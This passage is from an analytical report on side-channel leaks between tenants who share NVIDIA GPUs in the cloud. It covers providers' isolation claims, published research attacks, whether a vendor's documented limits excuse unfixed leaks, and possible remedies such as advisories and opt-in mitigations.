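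Unrelated customers very likely share GPUs, but the large providers don't publish how they place VMs. The products are open to any customer, and a provider would lose most of the savings if it left the rest of a GPU empty. When Zhang and colleagues attacked MIG on Puzl Cloud, they got three separate accounts onto one GPU. AWS's *Amazon AppStream 2.0 adds support for fractional GPU instances* (2025), a notice about its desktop-streaming service, also describes "shared GPU capacity".

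Even support staff may have to infer that a GPU is shared. In *Need full CUDA support (for vLLM, PyTorch, tensor ops, etc.)* (Reddy, 2025), a Microsoft forum thread from April 2025, a customer wanted to run AI software that needed full CUDA support. The moderator explained that the customer's machine had a vGPU and that the physical GPU was "likely shared among multiple VMs". The moderator advised renting a whole GPU for compatibility. One thread proves little about customers in general, but in this one sharing came up only because software failed to run.

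### What the clouds tell their customers about leaks

Microsoft makes the strongest claim. It writes in *Choose the right size for your workload with NVads A10 v5* that its way of dividing the A10 provides "a strong, hardware-backed security boundary". It credits SR-IOV, a standard that lets one physical device appear to VMs as several separate devices. In an earlier invitation to try these machines, Microsoft told customers they "can securely run workloads on virtual GPUs".

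This choice of words matters because Microsoft's Windows criteria use "security boundary" for a separation that Microsoft intends to defend. Those criteria don't cover Azure's GPUs, and Microsoft may have meant only that one VM can't reach another's memory. Still, Jin and colleagues identified most website visits across this kind of separation on an A10, though they didn't measure the accuracy on Azure. NVIDIA doesn't treat the leak as a bug, so it doesn't back Microsoft's promise to Azure's customers against attacks that infer what another VM is doing.

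Vultr contradicted itself in its 2025 introduction. It answered the question "Are vGPUs shared?" with "No" and added that a customer's machine "never waits for other processes". But it also explained that plans with less than 10 GB of GPU memory use "temporal partitioning", in which VMs take turns. VMs on those plans do wait, and up to 20 of them could be using the same SMs. The answer was much closer to the truth for larger plans, which used MIG. Vultr also pointed customers with the most demanding security requirements to servers of their own. In *Explore GPU Variants*, stored in November 2026, Vultr now accurately defines vGPU as sharing a physical GPU among several VMs.

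Alibaba Cloud is careful about performance. It tells customers which machines share CPUs, gives the overselling ratio for one machine family, and names alternatives for customers who need dedicated CPUs. It says that each customer's GPU memory is exclusive, and its international edition links this to "data isolation and performance assurance". It recommends several of these machines for AI inference, the kind of work the clinic does. A customer would not learn from this that the VMs on an A10 also share one L2 cache and one last-level TLB.

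According to Alibaba Cloud's *What is cGPU?*, containers that share a GPU through its cGPU software "cannot interfere with each other's workloads". NVIDIA makes a promise that broad only for MIG, which divides the hardware. Software that controls memory and computing time in the driver doesn't divide the L2 cache, so Alibaba's claim is probably too strong if it covers small effects on timing.

AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that different customers' machines never share a CPU's L1 or L2 cache, or run threads on the same CPU complex, which rules out a whole class of leaks by design. AWS (2024) published the white paper containing this chapter 17 months before it sold its first fractional L4, when a customer who rented one of its GPUs typically got all of it. AWS's *Amazon EC2 G6 Instances* still describes the ordinary L4 machines that way. If two customers now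 rent parts of one L4, they share the GPU's L2 cache, which is the kind of sharing that AWS refuses to allow on its CPUs. A customer who knows the CPU rule could easily assume that it also covers the GPU.

The Azure, Alibaba, Vultr and Google pages for these products do not mention that another customer might infer something from shared GPU hardware. NVIDIA's vGPU documentation would not have prompted the companies to mention it.

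### What is known about operators' practice

Apparently, no public survey of operators, audit of GPU clouds or academic measurement shows how often strangers share a GPU under the weaker modes, so neither side of the *PAGE404* dispute can cite a figure. The breach at NHN Cloud is the most prominent recent incident at a cloud with NVIDIA hardware, and nobody has publicly connected it to GPU sharing.

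The closest thing to direct evidence is *Building flexible GPU clouds with HAMi at DaoCloud*, a case study from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which looks after Kubernetes. One of the Chinese company's two platforms, D.run, is a public cloud for individual developers and small teams. DaoCloud divides its GPUs into slices with HAMi, open-source software for Kubernetes. CNCF calls the slices "vGPUs", but they don't come from NVIDIA's product of that name, which DaoCloud avoided partly because of license fees. Customers choose a slice size in a marketplace, and DaoCloud deliberately sells somewhat more capacity than it has.

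DaoCloud's public platform looks like a cloud where strangers share GPUs in containers, without MIG or a separate VM for each customer, but CNCF doesn't state that slices of one card go to different customers. It does say that each region now runs far more services per GPU. HAMi covers more than 10,000 cards across DaoCloud's public and private platforms, but it isn't clear how many are on the public one. CNCF describes isolation between teams as a requirement of the private platform, which DaoCloud meets with quotas and access rules. It doesn't discuss what one public customer might learn about another, though such a discussion would be unlikely in a success story about software that CNCF supports.

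*DeepShare* (2026) presents a scheduler for clusters with many tenants that uses MPS to run pairs of jobs on one GPU. The designers know that MPS doesn't prevent jobs from competing for SMs or memory bandwidth, so they predict how much two jobs will slow each other down before pairing them. If a job runs too slowly for three checks in a row, the scheduler removes its lower-priority partner. Their system also cleans up after pods that crash. The designers respond sensibly to the limits that NVIDIA documents in detail, and they treat the choice of which jobs share a GPU as a question of speed.

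Some operators choose more isolation than they need. *MIG Partitioning, Placement Geometry, and Stranded Capacity* (2026), a practitioner's guide, reports that many administrators choose MIG to get fractional GPUs "without a strict requirement for hard isolation". If that is typical, the number of MIG users would be weak evidence of how many operators understand the weaker modes. Some tenants also have the strongest separation only because their operator wanted fractional GPUs.

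### Sharing inside one company

Much of this sharing happens within a single organization. A customer of EKS, GKE or AKS typically rents a machine with a whole GPU and divides it among its own pods, so the customer is the operator. AWS's suggestion that several developers share a GPU makes good sense there, because the developers are colleagues. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports NVIDIA Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) for generative AI* (2025) describes a feature for the same audience, which lets administrators split GPUs into MIG instances for their own teams and give each team a quota.

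However, colleagues don't always have the right to see each other's data. A hospital's researchers may handle records that its billing staff must never see. A leak between the two groups matters less than one between rivals, partly because the hospital can investigate and dismiss an attacker, but it could still break a rule about patient data.

A company that rents a GPU and resells it, like the hosting company with the T4s, is a harder case. AWS or Microsoft separates that company from other cloud customers by giving it whole GPUs, but the company alone decides how to separate the law firm from the clinic. Its administrator would read in the platform guides that time-slicing suits "several users", and would have to notice that AWS's example is developers sharing a machine for notebooks. Nobody seems to have counted these resellers either.

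### Why operators share anyway

Operators have strong reasons to share GPUs. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review of how clouds run language models, explains that cloud providers pack more workloads onto each GPU to recover the high cost of the hardware, and warns that this weakens isolation between tenants. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* describes the waste when small speech models each occupy an entire GPU but use only a fraction of its memory.

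DaoCloud's results suggest how much an operator can gain. After it switched from whole cards to slices, average utilization exceeded 80% per card, and GPU-related operating costs fell by 20–30%. CNCF doesn't give a utilization figure from before the switch or define utilization, which operators measure in different ways. Google's "duty cycle" is the percentage of time during which a GPU was processing anything, so a program that kept a single SM busy could score 100%. The cost savings are therefore more informative. Customers also benefit if they pay only for the part of a GPU they need. The clinic might not be able to afford its own language model if it had to rent a whole H100.

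An operator who shares an A100 among several small models may not have to give up throughput to get MIG's stronger isolation. NVIDIA tested a voice assistant's speech models on an A100 and handled about 1.00 requests per second per GPU with MIG, compared with 0.76 under time-slicing, which loses time switching between programs. This is one benchmark by the company that sells the hardware, and other workloads may fit MIG's fixed partition sizes badly. The T4, A10 and L4, which are used in many of the cheapest GPU shares on the market, don't support MIG.

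## Is a published limit a good reason to leave a leak unfixed?

Suppose a hosting company reads a vendor's manual, picks a cheap way of sharing GPUs, and puts a law firm and a clinic on the same GPU. A researcher then shows that the firm can learn something about the clinic. The vendor replies that it delivered what the manual described. It adds that the company could have picked a mode with stronger isolation, and that a fix would slow down thousands of customers who are happy with the cheap one.

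This is a serious argument. Programs that share hardware nearly always affect each other's timing, so a vendor that had to remove every leak could hardly sell shared hardware. Clear limits also let buyers choose. A student who trains a practice model on public data has little to hide and may sensibly prefer a cheaper share to a more private one. If every share had to meet the clinic's needs, the student would have to pay for protection that is of little use to them.

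The argument needs five premises:

1. The vendor published the limit before the customer chose the mode.
2. The limit covers this kind of leak.
3. The customer could have used a stronger mode.
4. The stronger mode stops the leak.
5. A fix would cost users more than the leak does.

NVIDIA has used parts of this argument in its recorded answers, but never all of it. It called an MPS crash expected behavior, citing the limit that MPS doesn't isolate errors. It told Kim and colleagues that leaks like theirs are hard to remove without losing speed, and recommended MIG, a mode with stronger isolation.

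### What the customer knew

A published limit can excuse a vendor only toward customers who could have read it in time. MPS customers could, because NVIDIA's May 2025 guide explained how a crash spreads, and the crash in the forum thread happened that November. For time-sliced vGPU, the phrase "non-strict isolation requirements" comes from an edition NVIDIA published after rejecting the TLB report, and nobody has shown that earlier customers saw anything similar.

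A warning can also come too late if the provider has already bought its GPUs. A provider that owns a rack of A10s, for example, can't respond by turning on MIG, because the A10 doesn't support it.

AMD has used a published *threat model* to exclude side channels. The threat model states which attacks SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential computing in VMs, is meant to resist. When researchers sent AMD a study of side channels in a similar Intel product, the company replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that the techniques were "already known, documented, and out-of-scope behaviors" under that threat model. AMD gave the same answer in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* to a study in which a malicious hypervisor spied on VMs through features that divide and monitor cache and memory bandwidth.

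A customer may dislike this exclusion but can learn of it before buying. NVIDIA's statements about its four sharing modes contain no such exclusion. They don't mention side channels, and that omission doesn't serve as a warning, because an operator can't tell whether NVIDIA deliberately excluded such leaks or never considered them.

Even a clear warning may not reach the person who is harmed. The hosting company reads the manual, but the clinic often can't see which mode it is using. NVIDIA could fairly say that it has no contract with the clinic and that the hosting company should pass the warning on, but NVIDIA would first have to warn the hosting company.

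The attack in *PAGE404* is an extreme case because the victim didn't have to use the GPU at all. The attacker timed how long the driver took to move pages into GPU memory, and used the delays to identify which of 25 benchmark programs the victim was running on the CPU, with F1 scores of up to 89%. A tenant who doesn't use the GPU never agreed to any GPU sharing mode and would have no reason to read a GPU manual.

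### Which customers can move to a stronger mode?

NVIDIA usually recommends MIG, which only some of its GPUs support. The table draws on NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs*, Red Hat's *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)* and NVIDIA's *Scaling the AI-Ready Data Center*.

| GPU | Generation | Maximum MIG instances | Graphics under MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4, A10, L4 | Turing, Ampere, Ada | None | – |
| A30 | Ampere | 4 | No |
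| A100 | Ampere | 7 | No |
| H100, H200 | Hopper | 7 | No |
| B200, GB200 | Blackwell | 7 | No |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Blackwell | 4 | With some instance types |
| RTX PRO 5000 (48 GB) | Blackwell | 2 | With some instance types |
| RTX PRO 4500 Server Edition | Blackwell | 2 | Advertised |

A product's name doesn't always show whether a GPU can use MIG. In the forum thread *RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell 72GB*, a user reported being unable to enable MIG on the 72 GB version of that card, although it worked on the 48 GB version in the same computer.

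#### Workloads that MIG excludes

For years, graphics was the main workload that MIG excluded. NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations* states that programs can't use OpenGL, Vulkan or other graphics interfaces under MIG, except with certain instance types on the RTX PRO 6000. Jin and colleagues gave this as the reason MIG didn't suit virtual desktops. The people whose browsing they could identify were using such desktops, so advising them to use MIG would have been useless even on an A100.

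A provider can now give a virtual desktop its own MIG instance by buying cards from the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell series, which NVIDIA describes as its first MIG-capable GPUs designed for both graphics and computing. But NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles* lists only two graphics instance types for the 48 GB RTX PRO 5000. One takes a quarter of the card, and the card can hold only one such instance at a time. The other takes the whole card. The firm's desktop and the clinic's therefore couldn't each have a graphics instance on that card. On NVIDIA's developer forum, a user with an RTX PRO 6000 reported that most applications ran well in a graphics instance but that ray tracing, a method of drawing realistic light, did not appear to work.

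Two other exclusions affect AI customers. NVIDIA doesn't support MIG-backed vGPU for Windows VMs on the H100, so those VMs must use time-sliced vGPU. With driver release R570, MIG instances can exchange data directly only if they are on the same GPU, which is a problem for models spread across several GPUs.

#### Licenses and permissions

NVIDIA sells vGPU for Compute, the version for AI and other computing, only as part of a paid software package, NVIDIA AI Enterprise. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Architecture vGPU Types*, the time-sliced and MIG-backed variants on the RTX PRO 4500 both require a license for this package. A provider that already runs time-sliced vGPU can therefore switch to MIG-backed vGPU without a different license, as long as its cards support MIG. But a company that shares GPUs between containers would have to start paying for the package if it moved its tenants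 to VMs with vGPUs.

The clinic has to rely on the machine's operator to follow NVIDIA's advice to "users" to adopt MIG. Turning MIG on or off requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a Linux privilege that gives broad control of the machine, and the administrator first has to stop any monitoring software that is using the driver.

On some machines, the most isolated way to share a GPU is a MIG instance inside a container, which is the setup the researchers attacked. The GH200 is one such machine, because it has an Arm processor and *PAGE404* notes that NVIDIA doesn't offer vGPU on Arm.

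Almost every customer can get stronger isolation by renting a whole GPU, but a customer with a twelfth of an A10 would need twelve times as much hardware. A vendor that relies on this option to justify leaving a leak unfixed is telling customers with secrets not to share GPUs, and should say so directly.

### When the stronger mode leaks too

The stronger mode can be imperfect as long as it stops the leak in question. MIG, for example, should stop the attack by Kim and colleagues.

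However, the clinic wants its secret kept regardless of how it might leak. Under time-slicing, a neighbor could usually tell which neural network the clinic was training. If the clinic moved to MIG on an H100 to avoid this, it would be exposed to the barrier attack, which Gu and colleagues used to tell, in most cases, which language model a neighbor was running. On a GH200, *PAGE404* did the same for 20 language models through page migration, with an F1 score of up to 93.7%.

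Moving to MIG would still be worthwhile because it divides the L2 cache, prevents one tenant from taking another's memory, and contains crashes. NVIDIA also seems to stand behind its reliability promise. Vulners' *CVE-2026-24197* describes a flaw in how NVIDIA's Linux driver sets up MIG partitions. The flaw could corrupt data or cause a hang, and it received a CVE identifier.

The option to use MIG no longer justifies leaving the weaker mode unfixed, at least for customers who want to hide which model they run. A vendor that closes a report by recommending another mode should reconsider the report when that mode turns out to leak the same secret.

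NVIDIA has done something similar for *Rowhammer*, an attack that changes bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows. After researchers demonstrated it on a GPU in 2025, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which detects and repairs changed bits, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. ECC stopped the first attacks. OSG (2026), a consortium for shared research computing, told its members that a later attack called GPUThor overwhelmed ECC by changing several bits at once. NVIDIA updated its guidance, but GPUThor has no CVE identifier.

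Even customers with a whole GPU can be exposed to leaks. Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025) found in *NVBleed* that activity on NVLink leaked between VMs on Google Cloud. Their attack on a VM running the 3D program Blender reached F1 scores above 88%. This finding is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's statement to the *PAGE404* researchers that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, unless Google places only one customer's VMs on such a machine. It also supports the vendors' general point that customers can reduce leaks by paying more but can't eliminate them.

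### What a fix would cost

Slowing every user to protect a few may be wrong, but that depends on the alternatives. Suppose a provider has 100 GPUs with four tenants on each, and emptying the TLB after every turn slows AI programs by 2%, as estimated earlier.

| Tenants who need privacy | Empty the TLB on all GPUs | Give each of them a whole GPU | Empty the TLB only on their GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
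| 1 | 2 GPUs' worth of work | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 2 | 7.5 | 0.2 |

A tenant who moves from a quarter of a GPU to a whole one uses another three-quarters of a GPU. The figures in the last column are for tenants who are all on different GPUs, and they would be lower if the provider put several of these tenants on the same GPU.

Moving such tenants to their own GPUs is cheaper than slowing everyone down if there are one or two of them out of 400, but more expensive if there are three or more. An optional fix costs far less than either, even at the much higher estimate of 17% for graphics programs. The objection about slowing every user is therefore a good argument only against a mandatory fix.

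The calculation covers only the TLB leak, relies on an untested estimate, and leaves out NVIDIA's work of building and supporting the option. For leaks that come from a chip's design and have no known software fix, such as the barrier leak, there may be no option to switch on.

### Where the argument succeeds and fails

| Premise | MPS crash | Time-slice leak | vGPU TLB leak | MIG barrier leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
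| Limit published in time | Yes | Yes, but only a general one | Not shown | No, NVIDIA published a promise instead |
| Limit covers the leak | Yes | No | Doubtful | No |
| Stronger mode available | Usually | On GPUs with MIG, which excludes the three cards tested | Not for desktops on an A10; now on some Blackwell cards | Only a whole GPU |
| Stronger mode stops it | Probably | Probably, but untested | Not on Ampere; improved since, according to NVIDIA | Yes |
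| Fix costs more than the leak | Doubtful | Plausible, but unmeasured | Doubtful for AI programs | Unknown |

The argument works for the MPS crash because NVIDIA described the problem in detail beforehand and offers alternatives, MIG and vGPU, that both promise to contain faults. Its weak premise is that a fix would be too burdensome. Liu and colleagues contained most memory faults by changing the driver, and NVIDIA has begun to contain some faults itself. A published limit can mean that a vendor doesn't owe customers a fix, but providing one may still be a good idea.

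The case for leaving the time-slice leak unfixed rests on cost and the availability of MIG, not on the published limit. NVIDIA gave those two reasons, which makes its reply easier to defend than if it had cited the manual. However, the owner of an RTX 4090 still has no stronger isolation mode on that card.

The argument for leaving the TLB leak unfixed was weak at every step in March 2025. Providers of virtual desktops had no clear warning and no MIG instance that could run graphics, and the fix might have been acceptable to many AI customers. Newer cards now offer an alternative, but they don't help tenants on the A10s that cloud providers still rent out.

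A vendor can't cite a published limit as a reason to leave the barrier leak unfixed, because NVIDIA promised that one MIG client cannot affect another. If Hopper GPUs can't be repaired, that is a good reason not to repair them, but it doesn't justify continuing to describe MIG instances as "fully independent", as NVIDIA does in its announcement for the RTX PRO 4500.

If a fix would do more harm than the leak, a vendor can justify leaving the leak unfixed even if it never published a limit. But customers then need to know about the leak so they can decide what to put on a shared GPU.

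### Remedies short of a full fix

#### An advisory without a patch

The easiest remedy is to tell customers. AMD has a separate type of notice, the security brief, for potential vulnerabilities without a CVE identifier and for research that it believes doesn't affect its products. It has published dozens, many about side channels. NVIDIA has also warned customers about a hardware weakness it can't patch, in its guidance on Rowhammer. But the studies of the time-slice, TLB and barrier leaks record only what NVIDIA told the researchers and mention no notice to customers.

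Gu and colleagues give the best reason for such a notice. They argue that the risk is worse when users trust MIG to prevent all leakage between tenants and so don't add their own defenses. They also expect that their findings may lead vendors to update their guidance to customers.

EGI SVG, the group that handles software vulnerabilities for a European network of research computing centers, went further than NVIDIA in its response to GPU Rowhammer. It advised sites to avoid sharing GPUs between tenants and to turn on ECC where possible. This advice addresses changed bits rather than side channels, but operators can follow it immediately, without a patch.

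Advice is less useful if customers can't follow it. AMD's briefs recommend constant-time algorithms, which take the same time whatever secret they process. This works well for encryption keys. For the clinic, the secret may be the length of a letter, and hiding it would mean making every answer take as long as the longest. With the small model that Gu and colleagues tested, an answer of 30 tokens would then take as long as one of 100, more than three times its normal time.

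#### An opt-in mitigation

An optional protection does more for people than a published limit, which only informs them. AMD's process isolation mode is one example, and operators of time-sliced vGPU can already choose an equal or fixed share schedule to hide the length of a tenant's turns. But someone has to know about the option and turn it on, usually the operator rather than the tenant at risk.

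Some researchers would rather have defenses switch on automatically. Kim and colleagues note that a system can save performance by enabling protection only when it detects an attack. But their own attack would be hard to detect, because it causes few of the cache misses that existing detectors count. Jin and colleagues suggest that tenants check for unusually frequent TLB misses and, if they find them, pause their work or move their VM. That could help against the TLB attack, but a clinic with a few office staff is unlikely to do it.

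*PAGE404* proposes deeper changes, in which NVIDIA would give each MIG instance its own page-migration counters and isolate the driver's work for each one. The paper says vGPU might separate the drivers, but warns that the leak might then move to the vGPU Manager, which all the VMs share.

#### A versioned statement of what each mode defends

A vendor could also state which separations it will defend for each mode, GPU generation and software release. Microsoft does this for Windows, with a list of boundaries and a record of revisions. AMD does this in part through its threat models, which it can tie to particular products. When researchers used an optical attack to read data from one type of AMD chip, the company called the attack "outside of the threat model for AMD 7-series FPGAs", according to SecurityWeek.

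NVIDIA's entry for time-slicing might state that page tables protect each tenant's memory, that tenants may infer one another's activity from timing, and that operators shouldn't combine tenants who need to keep that activity secret. The entry for MIG would have to distinguish between Ampere, which shares its last-level TLB, and Hopper, where kernel launches cause barriers. A dated list of changes would also have shown operators when NVIDIA dropped its advice to use MPS only for cooperative processes.

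Apparently, no researcher or official body has proposed such a statement specifically for shared GPUs. It would help both sides in a dispute, because NVIDIA could cite an exclusion that plainly covers the leak, or a researcher could cite a promise that plainly forbids it. The risk is that a vendor would exclude every side channel in every mode. Customers could at least see that and compare it with what other vendors offer, and NVIDIA would have trouble publishing such an exclusion for MIG while promising that one client "cannot impact" another. A new exclusion should apply only from its publication date, since operators who had already bought GPUs couldn't have taken it into account.
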